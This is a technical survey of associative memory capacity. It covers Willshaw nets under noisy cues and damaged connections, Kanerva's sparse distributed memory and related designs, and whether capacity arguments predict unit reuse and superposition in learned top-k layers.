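Willshaw calculated how missing and wrong cue units affect a net with a million units in each layer. He set the threshold to the number of correct units in the cue, so that all the correct outputs turn on, and allowed about one spurious unit per recall. For each type of cue, he found the pattern size and load that store the most information.

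| Share of the pattern's units present in the cue | Share of the cue's active units that are correct | Active units per pattern | Load | Pairs stored | Bits per 100 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 17 | 0.45 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 55 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 | 0.24 | 7.0 × 10⁸ | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 32 | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 6 |
| 90% | 50% | 18 | 0.12 | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 11 |
| 50% | 90% | 31 | 0.30 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 17 |

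In every case the cue needs about 16 correct units. If only half of a pattern's units appear in the cue, the pattern must have about 32 units, and doubling the size of a pattern quadruples the number of connections it uses. Wrong units in the cue also require a lower load, because they give every output more chances to reach the threshold. Even so, the net in the third row stores 120 pairs for each unit in a layer, and each unit belongs to about 3,800 patterns on average.

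Willshaw concluded from results like those in the last two rows that extra units do more harm than missing ones. Extra units do reduce the stored information more, but the net with many extra units stores slightly more pairs because its patterns are smaller.

With the pattern size fixed at ten, a complete cue at half load in the running example produces about one spurious unit. If one cue unit is missing, a wrong output needs nine connections instead of ten, and the expected number of spurious units doubles to two. If the cue is complete but has one extra unit, a wrong output can reach the threshold of ten through any ten of the eleven cue units, and the expected number rises to six.

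To get back to one spurious unit, we have to store fewer pairs. If we know how many cue units are correct and set the threshold accordingly, the capacities for n = 1,024 and k = 10 are roughly:

| Units affected | Missing from the cue | Added to the cue | Replaced by wrong units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,270 | 7,270 | 7,270 |
| 1 | 6,500 | 5,600 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 5,700 | 4,600 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 980 |

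Extra active units do more harm than missing ones when there are only a few errors, but with five errors the difference disappears. At that point the net works at a load of about a quarter, meaning that about a quarter of its connections are on. Each missing unit leaves a wrong output needing one fewer connection, which makes a false match about four times as likely.

The last column applies to a code that always has ten active units, so a wrong unit replaces each missing one. When half the cue is wrong, the net stores fewer pairs than it has units.

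### Damaged connections

Willshaw also calculated what happens if some of the connections that storage switched on are later lost. This damage affects some outputs more than others, whereas a missing cue unit lowers the count of every correct output equally. The two are therefore not equivalent, although he had earlier said they were. In the running example, if 5% of the active connections are lost, a correct output keeps all ten of its connections only 60% of the time. With the threshold still at ten, about four of the ten correct outputs would fail to turn on.

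The threshold must therefore be lower, and the patterns need more units to keep the counts of correct and wrong outputs apart. For the million-unit net, losing 5% of the active connections reduces Willshaw's capacity from 2.0 × 10⁹ pairs to 5.6 × 10⁸, and losing half reduces it to 3.9 × 10⁷. The best pattern size rises from 17 units to 27 and 84, respectively.

The sharp fall at 5% is partly due to his approximation, which overestimates the errors. Counting the errors exactly, and again allowing one missing and one spurious unit per recall, gives about 1.3 × 10⁹ pairs for patterns of 17 units and a threshold of 15.

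### A fixed or variable number of active units

Suppose that each unit is active independently with probability k/n, so a pattern has k active units only on average. In the running example, the number of active units then has a standard deviation of about three. A cue with only five active units has a threshold of five, and at half load it turns on about 32 wrong outputs. Cues with more than ten active units turn on fewer wrong outputs than usual, but not enough to offset the extra ones from small cues. On average, each recall turns on about seven wrong outputs instead of one, and to get back to one we would have to store about 3,900 pairs instead of 7,270.

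Willshaw worked out the best case for large nets. If the number of active cue units follows a binomial distribution with mean k, a wrong output turns on with a probability of about

exp(−k(1 − p)),

compared with pᵏ when the number is fixed. Allowing one spurious unit per recall now requires k = ln n/(1 − p), and the information per connection is

−(1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When the number of active units varies, capacity peaks at 0.53 bits at a load of 63%, compared with 0.69 bits at 50% when the number is fixed. The best average pattern size is 1.9 log₂ n, almost twice the best size for a fixed number.

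Willshaw states that the net then stores a quarter as many patterns, but his equations give about 40% as many, because the higher load partly offsets the increase in pattern size. Only the number of active units in the cue matters here, since variation in the output patterns doesn't change the threshold.

Amari had also said that his model would perform much worse if the number of active units varied. Gripon and colleagues disagree, because they proved a capacity of the order n²/(ln n)² for patterns of variable size. The two positions are compatible. Willshaw averages errors over all patterns, so a few unusually small cues contribute a large share of the errors, while Gripon and colleagues require only that a given pattern is almost certain to be recalled. In a large enough net, a given pattern is almost certain to have close to the average number of active units. But the net must be very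 large, because even with a million units and an average of 14 active, the standard deviation is almost four.

A top-k layer avoids this loss if its patterns serve as cues and all k kept values are nonzero.

### Threshold recall and winner-take-all recall

To use a threshold, one has to know how many of the cue's units are correct. Winner-take-all recall needs only k, the number of units that should turn on. Gripon and colleagues compare the two methods in auto-associative nets:

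1. Each unit computes the usual count, to which its connection to itself now also contributes.
2. In threshold recall, every unit whose count reaches a preset number turns on. In winner-take-all recall, we rank the counts and turn on the k units with the highest ones. Units that tie with the last winner also turn on, so there may be more than k.
3. The active units are either the final answer or the cue for another round.

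If the cue is only incomplete and we stop after one round, the two methods give the same result, because every correct unit has the highest possible count. For patterns with an average of ln n active units, Gripon and colleagues proved that the limit in very large nets is

M = −ln(1 − e^(−1/c)) n²/(ln n)²,

where c is the fraction of the pattern present in the cue. The constant falls from the earlier 0.459 for a complete cue to 0.34 for 80% of the pattern and 0.145 for half of it.

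When recall runs for several rounds, a fixed threshold no higher than the number of active cue units lets units turn on but never off, so recall always settles but can't remove wrongly active units. A threshold that changes each round can remove them, but recall may never settle. In one example, six patterns connect units 1 and 5 to each of units 2, 3 and 4, and only the units with the most active inputs turn on in each round. Starting from unit 1, the net activates units 1 to 4, then only unit 1, and repeats this cycle forever.

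Willshaw tested repeated recall on a small net with 64 units and 20 stored patterns of 12 units each. Given half of each pattern, the net recalled nine of the 20 perfectly in one round and 14 after feeding its output back repeatedly. The total number of errors fell only from 17 to 16, because feedback made recall of some of the other patterns worse.

The gain from repeated recall can be much larger in a net with one active unit per block. In *Storing non-uniformly distributed messages in networks of neural cliques*, Boguslawski, Gripon and colleagues (2013) stored 15,000 random messages in eight blocks of 256 units and cued each one with four of its eight units. Their formula for a single round predicts an error in 83% of recalls. With repeated winner-take-all recall in each block, the simulated net failed in 2.9% of recalls.

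Winner-take-all recall also returns an answer when the cue resembles nothing in the memory. In the running example at half load, a random ten-unit cue brings only about one output to a threshold of ten, so the threshold method's nearly empty output shows that the cue is unfamiliar. Winner-take-all recall would turn on about eleven outputs, most with a count of nine, and the result would look much like a normal answer.

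### Nets with only some of the connections

Choosing the outputs with the highest counts works poorly if each output is connected to only some of the inputs. A wrong output connected to many of the active inputs can have a higher count than a correct output connected to few.

Graham and Willshaw, in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, compared three ways of ranking the outputs. The simplest uses the count d. The next divides d by a, the number of active inputs connected to the output, which gives a score of 1 to every correct output if the cue has no wrong units. The last also corrects for r, the number of stored patterns to which the output belongs:

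1 − (1 − d/a)^(1/r).

As in the ordinary Willshaw net, outputs that belong to many patterns are the most likely to turn on by mistake. Suppose 3% of the inputs are active in each pattern and 40% of the active cue units are wrong. A correct output that belongs to 26 patterns then has an average d/a of 0.81, but a wrong output that belongs to 58 patterns averages 0.83 and turns on instead. After the correction, the correct output scores 0.06 and the wrong one 0.03, so the correct output turns on.

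Their net had 48,000 inputs with 1,440 active and 6,144 outputs with 180 active. They defined capacity as the number of stored pairs at which a recalled pattern contains one wrong unit. With perfect cues and between 10% and 90% of the connections present, dividing by *a* increased capacity two to four times. With 40% noise and more than 10% of the connections present, the full correction gave three to almost four times the capacity of simple counts, including when every connection was present.

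With perfect cues and scores corrected for a, this net stored 5,122 pairs with all its connections and 694 with 1% of them, so the sparsely connected version stored nearly 14 times as many pairs per connection. With 3% activity, a fully connected output receives input from far more active units than are needed to tell patterns apart. Graham and Willshaw found that a net stores the most information per connection when each output is connected to about log₂ n active inputs, where n is the number of outputs. In their net, this is about 13 of the 1,440 active inputs.

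### Top-k as a recall rule and as an activation function

A top-k layer uses the same kind of ranking as winner-take-all recall, but it has no earlier pattern to recover. The winners in recall can be checked against the stored pattern, while those in a top-k layer become the pattern for that input. So the fact that winner-take-all recall can correct errors doesn't show that a top-k layer corrects errors in its input.

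Fixing the number of active units in each pattern also doesn't fix how many patterns each unit belongs to. If the ten active units always come from the same 100, a layer of 1,024 units is in practice using a 10-of-100 code.

Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, make a related distinction between sparse codes and finely tuned neurons, which respond to few stimuli. They treat the two as equivalent only if the stimuli activate neurons evenly across the network.

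### Why common units and pairs fill up first

Even the recent proofs by Löwe and Vermet assume that every unit is equally likely to be active. Suppose instead that input unit i is active in a fraction fᵢ of the patterns and output unit j in a fraction fⱼ. If the input and output patterns are chosen independently, the connection between these units is on after M pairs with a probability of

1 − (1 − fᵢfⱼ)ᴹ.

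Connections between common units therefore fill up long before the rest.

For a worked example, let 64 of the 1,024 units in each layer be common and 960 rare. Every pattern has five common and five rare units, chosen at random within each group. If we treat the connections as independent, the net reaches one spurious unit per recall at about 1,440 pairs, a fifth of the usual capacity. Its connections are then in the following state:

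| Connections between | Share of all connections | Fraction on |
|---|---|---|
| Two common units | 0.4% | Over 99.9% |
| A common unit and a rare one | 12% | 44% |
| Two rare units | 88% | 4% |

Only 9% of the connections are on. At that load, the formula that assumes equal use of the units predicts almost no errors. But a wrong common output already has all five connections from the cue's common units, so only a missing connection from the cue's five rare units can keep it off. Nearly all the spurious units are therefore common. The average unit belongs to 14 patterns, but each common unit belongs to about 112 and each rare unit to seven or eight.

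Correlation reduces capacity even if all units are active equally often. Suppose the 1,024 units form 512 couples whose members are always active together. The load grows as before, but both members of a couple always have the same connections on. Ten active cue units then provide only five independent checks on each output, so the capacity falls to about 3,000 pairs, the same as when half the cue is missing.

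Boguslawski and colleagues observed both effects in their block network. When the values in the messages followed a Gaussian distribution, making some much more frequent than others, the error rate reached 4.7% with only 2,000 messages. In another test, each message contained either only odd or only even values. All values were equally frequent, but the network never used connections between odd and even units, so the others filled twice as fast. The network reached the same error rate with about 8,000 of these messages as with 15,000 random ones.

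Correlation doesn't always reduce capacity much. Gritsenko and colleagues cite a dense Hopfield memory whose capacity rises slightly when the values within each pattern form a Markov chain, in which each value depends on the one before it. Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, studied a dense associative memory, a Hopfield-type model with higher-order interactions. They varied the correlation between features separately from the distance between patterns. Capacity grew exponentially with distance, and correlation at a constant distance reduced it only slightly. These models use dense patterns and different storage rules, so the results may not apply to a sparse Willshaw net.

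With graded connections, correlated patterns can also have a useful effect. Gritsenko and colleagues explain that connections become strongest between units that are often active together. Such a group can become a stable state even if the network never stored it as a pattern. This is an error for an associative memory, but the group may represent attributes that many stored items share. The Willshaw rule can't build up these differences in strength.

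### Turning real data into suitable codes

One remedy is to give common values more units. Boguslawski and colleagues added two random bits to each value in their Gaussian messages, so that any of four units could represent it. This brought the error rate close to that for uniform messages. Choosing the least-used combination of bits, instead of a random one, was another option. They also tried Huffman coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes, and padded the shorter codes with random bits. This performed better still with the same number of additional units.

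Two extra bits make each block four times as large and multiply the number of possible connections by 16. Messages with the same value may also no longer share a unit, so the code preserves less of their similarity.

Sacouto and Wichert (2023), in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*, wanted to keep that similarity when encoding two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. If each pixel is a unit, many units are active far too often and others hardly ever. Their encoder instead divides its units into groups, each of which receives input from a small, randomly placed region of the image. Within a group, the unit whose stored prototype is closest to the region wins, and its prototype moves closer to that region.

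This competition ensures one active unit per group, but doesn't ensure that the units win equally often. Sacouto and Wichert therefore added a bias proportional to

1/B − fᵢ,

where B is the number of units in the group and fᵢ is a running estimate of how often unit i wins. A unit that wins too often is at a disadvantage until the others catch up.

With 1,024 units, the resulting codes used the units almost as evenly as random codes, and similar images still shared more units than dissimilar ones. When a Willshaw net completed these codes from partial cues, most of the units it turned on were correct, even when it stored about eight times as many patterns as it had units. Codes from a standard sparse coding method used the units only slightly less evenly, but the net's accuracy with them fell quickly as it filled. They were unusable for hetero-association, where the new codes performed almost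 as well as random ones. Even with the new codes, a very full net turned on some wrong units because some units were still used more than others.

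## How Kanerva's sparse distributed memory differs

A Willshaw net works best with sparse patterns, which Sacouto and Wichert's encoder has to learn to produce. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory accepts dense patterns and makes them sparse through fixed random connections, so this step requires no learning. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) presents it as a model of human long-term memory and a generalization of ordinary computer memory.

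### Hard locations, writing and reading

An ordinary computer memory with 20-bit addresses has about a million storage locations, one for each possible address. Kanerva wanted to use much longer binary patterns as addresses, typically 1,000 bits with ones and zeros equally likely. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, far too many to build a location for each, so the memory has locations for only a random sample of them, perhaps a million. Kanerva calls these hard locations. Each has a fixed 1,000-bit address and a set of counters, one for each bit of the data.

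The memory works as follows:

1. Given an address, it counts the bits in which that address differs from the address of each hard location. This count is the Hamming distance. Every location within a fixed distance, the activation radius, becomes active.
2. To write a pattern, it adds 1 to a counter in every active location if the corresponding data bit is 1, and subtracts 1 if the bit is 0.
3. To read, it activates locations by the same rule and adds up their counters separately for each bit. The output bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.
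4. If data and addresses have the same length, the output can serve as the address for another reading.

Writing never erases what a location already holds. If a location with empty counters receives 10010011 and then 10000011, its counters end at 2, −2, −2, 0, −2, −2, 2 and 2.

Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues (1988), in *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype*, explain the design with a simpler example, in which addresses are whole numbers and there is a hard location at 5.5, 15.5, 25.5 and so on. An address activates every location within 25 of it. Suppose we store one pattern at 139 and another at 169, and then read at 150. Of the five active locations, four hold the pattern from 139 and three hold the one from 169, so the memory returns the closer one wherever the two patterns disagree. If the memory had used only the location nearest to each address, the read would have found an empty location.

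The same voting can average out noise. Kanerva took a 256-bit picture of a circle, made nine copies with 20% of the bits changed at random, and stored each copy at its own address. He then read from the memory using a tenth noisy copy as the address, and read again using the output. The result was a nearly clean circle, which the memory had never stored.

The "sparse" in sparse distributed memory refers to the hard locations. *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory* (Kanerva, 1989) explains that practical memories can contain only a small subset of the possible locations. Activation is also sparse, since each address activates perhaps one location in a thousand. But the input is dense, with about half its bits on, and so is the output.

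### Kanerva's standard example

Two unrelated 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 bits, with a standard deviation of about 16. Kanerva's 1988 book uses an activation radius of 451 bits, roughly three standard deviations below the average, so an address activates about 1,000 of the million locations. The 1993 chapter uses a radius of 447 for the same memory, and this four-bit reduction more than halves the number of active locations, to 445.

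An address close to a stored one activates many of the same locations. Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014), in *Sparse distributed memory*, reconstruct Kanerva's calculation for a memory with 10,000 stored patterns, where each address activates 1,000 locations. Each location holds about ten patterns. If we read at an address 200 bits from the target, only 97 of the active locations hold the target pattern. Each output bit therefore depends on about 10,000 stored bits, of which 97 are copies of the correct bit and the rest are random.

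If each stored bit counts as +1 or −1, the random bits sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. The 97 correct copies make about 83% of the output bits correct. The output is about 170 bits from the target, which is closer than the original address was, and further readings can bring it closer.

Beyond a certain distance, reading is more likely to lead away from the target than towards it. Kanerva calls this the critical distance and puts it at 209 bits for this example. This distance shrinks as the memory fills. In the 1988 book, he treats the memory as full when the critical distance reaches zero, which happens at slightly under 100,000 patterns.

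Brogliato and colleagues found a much lower limit in simulations. With 1,000-bit addresses, the critical distance was already very small after 40,000 patterns. With 256-bit addresses, it was already very small after 20,000, although Kanerva had predicted a capacity of 112,000 to 137,000. They suspect that some locations fill sooner than others, because the number of locations an address activates varies.

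### The signal-to-noise estimate

Kanerva's 1993 chapter derives the capacity for reading at the exact address of a stored pattern. Let L be the number of hard locations, f the fraction of them that an address activates, and M the number of stored patterns. (Kanerva writes M for the locations and T for the patterns.) The addresses and data are random and independent.

The target pattern is in all fL active locations, so the correct value of each bit contributes fL to the sum on average. This is the signal. Any other stored pattern is in about f²L of the active locations. Its bit may have either sign, so its average contribution is zero, but it adds f²L(1 + f²L) to the variance. The number of active locations also varies, which adds another fL. The square of the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal divided by the standard deviation of the sum, is therefore

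ρ² = fL / [1 + fM(1 + f²L)].

With 445 active locations and 10,000 patterns, the signal is 445 and the standard deviation is 53, so ρ is about 8.4 and errors are extremely rare.

To find the best radius, we can divide the top and bottom of the formula by f:

ρ² = L / (1/f + M + f²LM).

If f is too small, the first term in the denominator is large, because the signal comes from only a few locations. If f is too large, the last term is large, because unrelated patterns share too many locations. The best value is

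f = (2LM)^(−1/3),

or 368 active locations for 10,000 patterns. No whole-number radius gives exactly this many. A radius of 446 activates 354, and Kanerva chose 447.

As L and M grow in proportion and f stays at its best value, the first and last terms grow more slowly than M. In a large memory, ρ² is therefore close to L/M. If one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable, ρ must be about 3.09, which gives

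M ≈ L/ρ² ≈ 0.105L.

For a million locations, the full formula gives 96,000 patterns.

The length of the addresses doesn't appear in any of these formulas. The addresses only have to be long enough that unrelated ones activate nearly unrelated sets of locations. Doubling the number of hard locations therefore doubles the number of patterns the memory can store, without making the patterns longer. But in a Hopfield memory, the length of the patterns also fixes the number of connections.

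The figure of 96,000 is close to the "slightly under 100,000" in the 1988 book, but it requires a smaller radius. At 96,000 patterns, the best radius activates only 173 locations. With 1,000 active locations, the same formula allows only about 52,000 patterns. Two unrelated patterns then share one active location on average, and sometimes several. When they share several, copies of the same wrong bit add together, so the overall variance is twice what it would be if the copies were independent.

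The calculation of the critical distance assumes that the copies are independent. Their dependence might explain part of the early saturation in the simulations of Brogliato and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, though, because they used each pattern as its own address, while Kanerva's formula assumes that data and addresses are unrelated.

Kanerva recommends storing only 1% to 5% as many patterns as there are hard locations, or 10,000 to 50,000 in the example. This leaves some capacity for correcting inaccurate addresses. The best radius is then somewhat larger, because a noisy address must share enough locations with the original. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) distinguishes the best radii for the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of patterns, and the amount of noise the memory can correct.

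### Keeler on information per connection

Adding hard locations also adds counters. *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models* (Keeler, 1986) reports that the memory stores the same amount of information per adjustable connection as a Hopfield memory.

For data of d bits, Kanerva's memory has dL counters and stores about L/ρ² d-bit patterns, or about 1/ρ² bits per counter. A Hopfield memory with d units has about d² connections and stores about d/ρ² d-bit patterns, which is also about 1/ρ² bits per connection. At an error rate of one bit in a thousand, both store about 0.1 bits per counter or connection.

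This result leaves out the fixed addresses of the hard locations. Including them halves the figure for Kanerva's memory when addresses and data have the same length. The result also treats each counter as one connection, although a counter needs several bits. For one-bit counters, Keeler obtained about 0.07 bits per connection, far below the Willshaw net's limit of 0.69.

Kanerva's memory therefore takes much more storage than a list of the same patterns. A list of 96,000 pairs of 1,000-bit addresses and data takes 192 million bits. Kanerva's memory needs a billion bits for the hard addresses, plus a billion counters. If each counter runs from −15 to 15 and takes five bits, the total is about 30 times the size of the list. The extra storage provides a fixed set of simple units that can all work in parallel, whichever patterns we store.

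### Chou's exponential capacity

Chou, in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory Is Exponential*, asks how many patterns an associative memory can hold if it must also correct a given fraction δ of wrong address bits. Every address within that distance of a stored one must retrieve the same data. Each stored pattern therefore takes up a whole sphere of addresses, and the 2ᵈ possible d-bit addresses have room for only so many spheres. For large d, the maximum grows as

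2^(d[1 − h(δ)]), where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

This limit applies to any associative memory of this general kind. Chou proved that Kanerva's memory can reach the same exponential rate if the radius and the number of hard locations are chosen correctly. The result contains an unknown factor that grows more slowly than the exponential, so it gives the growth rate but not the capacity for 1,000-bit addresses.

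The number of hard locations must also grow exponentially. If the memory has to correct cues with 10% of their bits wrong, Chou's formulas imply that making the addresses 100 bits longer multiplies the maximum number of patterns by about 10¹⁶ and the required number of locations by about 10²³. The number of patterns per location therefore falls as addresses get longer. Even if every cue is exact, the number of patterns grows at best at the same exponential rate as the number of locations.

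Chou also objects to the claim that capacity is proportional to the number of locations. For a fixed address length, capacity can't keep growing this way, because there are only so many addresses to tell apart. Beyond a certain point, extra locations protect the memory against failures but don't increase its capacity. With 1,000-bit addresses and a million locations, this limit doesn't matter in practice.

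### Jaeckel's selected coordinates

In Kanerva's design, every hard location compares all 1,000 address bits. *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Jaeckel, 1989) gives each location only ten randomly selected bit positions and a required value for each. The location activates if all ten match. A random address matches a given location with probability 1/2¹⁰, so it activates about 977 of a million locations.

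If two addresses differ in D of their 1,000 bits, a location can respond to both only if all ten of its positions are among the 1,000 − D on which they agree. The expected number of shared locations is therefore about 977(1 − D/1,000)¹⁰. Jaeckel compares this design with Kanerva's at a radius of 451:

| Bits in which two addresses differ | Shared locations, Kanerva's design | Shared locations, selected coordinates |
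|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 977 |
| 50 | 445 | 583 |
| 100 | 267 | 339 |
| 200 | 97 | 104 |
| 300 | 30 | 27 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.91 |

In Jaeckel's design, nearby addresses share more locations than in Kanerva's, and distant addresses share slightly fewer. The target therefore contributes more to the sum, and unrelated patterns contribute a little less. When the memory is read at an address 100 bits from the correct one, Jaeckel estimates that Kanerva's design can store 6,433 patterns with 99% of the bits correct, and that his own can store 11,972, although each location uses only 1% as many address bits.

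A second report by Jaeckel (1989) treats the two designs as extremes of one family. In this family, each location checks a selected set of address bits and becomes active if enough of them match. Kanerva's design is the case where a location checks every address bit, and the selected-coordinate design is the case where it checks only a few and all must match.

Kanerva also describes a version by Jaeckel for sparse addresses, with 100 of 1,000 bits on. A location is active when three particular address bits are on, so about one location in a thousand is active for a given address. These locations work like the masks of Minsky and Papert, except that their bits are chosen at random instead of to suit a particular task.

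### The memory as a two-layer network

Kanerva shows that the memory is also an ordinary feed-forward network. If we write the bits of addresses and data as +1 and −1, the two layers compute

y = step(Ax − θ) and z = sign(Cᵀy).

The input x is the address. Each row of A is the fixed address of one hard location, so every hard location is a hidden unit. The step function sets a hidden unit to 1 if its input reaches the threshold θ, and to 0 otherwise. For 1,000-bit addresses and a radius of 451, θ is 98. The columns of the counter matrix C are the weights into the output units, and storing a pattern changes only C.

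In the standard example, about 1,000 of the hidden layer's million units are active. Keeler compares this to the sparse coding in the Willshaw net, and *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) also describes the memory as turning dense addresses into sparse high-dimensional representations. But the hidden pattern depends only on a 1,000-bit address, so it can contain at most 1,000 bits of information, whereas specifying an arbitrary set of 1,000 units out of a million would take about 11,400 bits.

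The number of active hidden units varies somewhat from one address to another. Kanerva mentions the option of activating a fixed number of the closest locations instead. The hidden layer is then a top-k layer with fixed random weights, and its active units all have the value 1. Keeler notes that this removes the variation in the signal. With 10,000 patterns and 445 locations active for every address, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 8.4 to 9.1.

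### How many patterns each hidden unit serves

With n = L hidden units and k = fL of them active, the average unit reuse Mk/n is simply fM. For a million hard locations, this gives:

| Patterns stored | Active locations per pattern | Patterns per location |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 445 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 52,000 | 1,000 | 52 |
| 96,000 | 173 | 17 |

The last two rows show the memory at its capacity for exact addresses, with one wrong bit in a thousand. With the smaller radius, the memory stores nearly twice as many patterns, but each location is used for only a third as many. Greater reuse of hidden units therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater capacity.

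Kanerva's memory reuses its hidden units, or locations, even when there are enough to give each pattern ten of its own, as there are with 96,000 patterns. It can't reserve locations for particular patterns because their addresses are fixed before it receives any data. For a new address to activate about 1,000 locations, each location must respond to about one in a thousand of all possible addresses. So when we store 10,000 random patterns, about ten of them will activate any given location.

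In a random collection, most pairs of patterns that share a location aren't noticeably similar. An address that only just activates a location agrees with it on 549 of 1,000 bits, compared with 500 for an unrelated address. Two stored addresses that activate the same location differ in about 494 bits on average, almost as many as two random ones. Similar addresses do activate many of the same locations.

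The designer can choose how much reuse there is. Kanerva shows that the design becomes an ordinary computer memory if it has a location for every possible address, a radius of zero and one-bit counters. Each address then activates only its own location. Increasing the radius makes the memory distributed, and the expected reuse is fM whatever the random patterns are.

If the stored addresses form clusters, as they can in real data, the locations near the clusters will receive many patterns and others almost none. Keeler's remedy is to draw the hard addresses from the same distribution as the data and adjust the radius to keep the number of active locations constant. This adapts the hidden layer to the data in advance, but doesn't train it to reduce errors.

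Kanerva also considers adjusting the hard addresses during training. He notes that this would make the memory more like a network trained by back-propagation, which adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce the output error. Reuse would then depend on what the hidden units learn as well as how many are active.

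## Does the capacity argument predict unit reuse in a top-k layer?

Classical memories reuse units heavily because randomness determines which units are active. The Willshaw net receives random patterns, and Kanerva's memory uses fixed random addresses to select the active locations. A top-k layer learns which inputs activate each unit, so it could learn to give each feature its own unit. The capacity results predict reuse only if we add several premises about features, later layers and training, and some of these premises are doubtful.

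### Two readings of the same active units

Suppose a layer has four units and keeps two active, which allows six patterns. The units might stand for rain, wind, frost and fog, with every input having two of these features. Or the layer might represent six unrelated features, such as six towns, one at a time. Each town would then have a code of two units, and each unit would belong to three codes. If all six patterns are equally common, a complete record of the layer's activity looks the same in both cases, so we have to compare the patterns with the inputs to tell which interpretation is right.

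The same holds for any n and k. If k features are present and each has its own unit, the layer represents n features and each unit belongs to one feature's code. If one feature is present and uses all k units, the layer can represent C(n,k) features, and each unit belongs to C(n − 1, k − 1) codes. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, that is about 3.3 × 10²¹ codes per unit. Both cases use all C(n,k) activity patterns, so the number of patterns doesn't determine how many features a unit serves. Intermediate codes use w units per feature, and at most k/w features fit into the layer at once.

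Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways of dividing up the same exponentially large set of patterns, and explains how a layer can mix them. If wind and fog never occur together, their joint pattern is unused and can represent a fifth feature, such as snow. The wind and fog units then each belong to two feature codes. Unused combinations therefore make reuse possible, but reuse is useful only if there is a fifth feature to represent.

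### When features must share units

With F features and w units per code, the average unit belongs to Fw/n feature codes. If Fw is at most n, we can give every feature its own units. If Fw is greater than n, the average is greater than 1, so at least one unit must belong to two or more codes.

Every feature needs at least one unit, so if there are more features than units, some features must share. If each feature uses several units, sharing becomes unavoidable with fewer features. This condition doesn't depend on k or the number of activity patterns, so even a huge number of different patterns doesn't force features to share units.

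The average also gives little information about how sharing is distributed. Suppose 1,024 units represent 1,100 features. A thousand features could each have their own unit, and the other hundred could each use a different pair of the remaining 24 units, which form 276 pairs. Those 24 units would belong to about eight codes each, but 98% of the layer would be monosemantic.

### The premises behind the argument for reuse

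The argument from capacity to reuse needs five premises:

1. There are more useful features than units.
2. Few features occur together.
3. Later layers can separate overlapping codes.
4. The benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference.
5. Training finds such codes.

The classical analyses bear mainly on whether overlapping codes can be separated.

The evidence that useful features outnumber units comes from attempts to list the features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite a study that identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. Its researchers thought the full number was probably still orders of magnitude higher. But such counts depend on what we call a feature. Four colours and four shapes can be counted as 16 coloured shapes, or as eight features that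 combine. The designer of a top-k layer can also give it more units than the number of features it is likely to need.

Features that we can read from a layer may not be useful to the network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. An AND is a new feature that is present when both of its inputs are. The network doesn't have to use these features, so finding a million of them wouldn't show that training had made room for them.

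The premise that few features occur together may fail too. A top-k layer limits the number of active units, not the number of features in the input. Hänni and colleagues consider it open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If an input has hundreds of relevant features, a layer with ten active units has to drop most of them, and it drops more when the codes are longer.

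Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout of every feature to come within a fixed error of 0 or 1, because a boundary between present and absent doesn't guarantee that a ReLU layer can compute with the features. In their example, the inputs are two numbers between −1 and 1, and each of two features is present when its number is positive. For each feature, a straight line separates the inputs where it is present from those where it is absent, but inputs can lie as close to the line as we like. The output of a ReLU layer changes only gradually with its input, so no such layer makes "both are positive" linearly separable. Overlapping codes meet the readout requirement only while interference stays small, which limits how many features can be present at once.

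Whether the benefit outweighs the interference depends on the features and how they share a unit. Shi and colleagues give an example with one unit and two independent features, each present with probability p. If the unit represents one feature and ignores the other, the expected squared error is p. If it takes the value +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, errors occur only when both are present, and the expected squared error is 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

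A top-k layer can't use this scheme, because it keeps the largest values and so discards strongly negative ones. It can distinguish features that share a unit only by their other active units, so each feature needs several of the k places. The example with one unit leaves out this requirement.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes from Adler and Shavit's results that models probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. This is plausible when neurons are scarce, but it doesn't imply that all features share neurons equally. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Scherlis and colleagues in which the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions. Sharing is optimal in that model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average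 fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It follows from this definition that an on/off feature meets the condition if it is present in fewer than about 21% of inputs.

Even if sharing would be optimal, training may not produce it. The result on random weights shows that a network can start with many readable combinations, but we need to know the weights to construct the readouts, and the theorem does not cover whether training would learn the readouts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, obtained shared or dedicated neurons on the same task by changing only how the loss weighted large errors.

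### How learned features differ from stored patterns

The classical formulas assume random, binary patterns that are all equally important. Learned features usually differ in all three respects, and the differences don't all push reuse in the same direction.

A dedicated unit can represent how strong a feature is. If two features with strengths 3 and 5 share a unit and their contributions add, its value is 8. A later layer may be able to work out the separate strengths from the other units in the two codes. This problem doesn't arise in a binary memory, whose units are only on or off.

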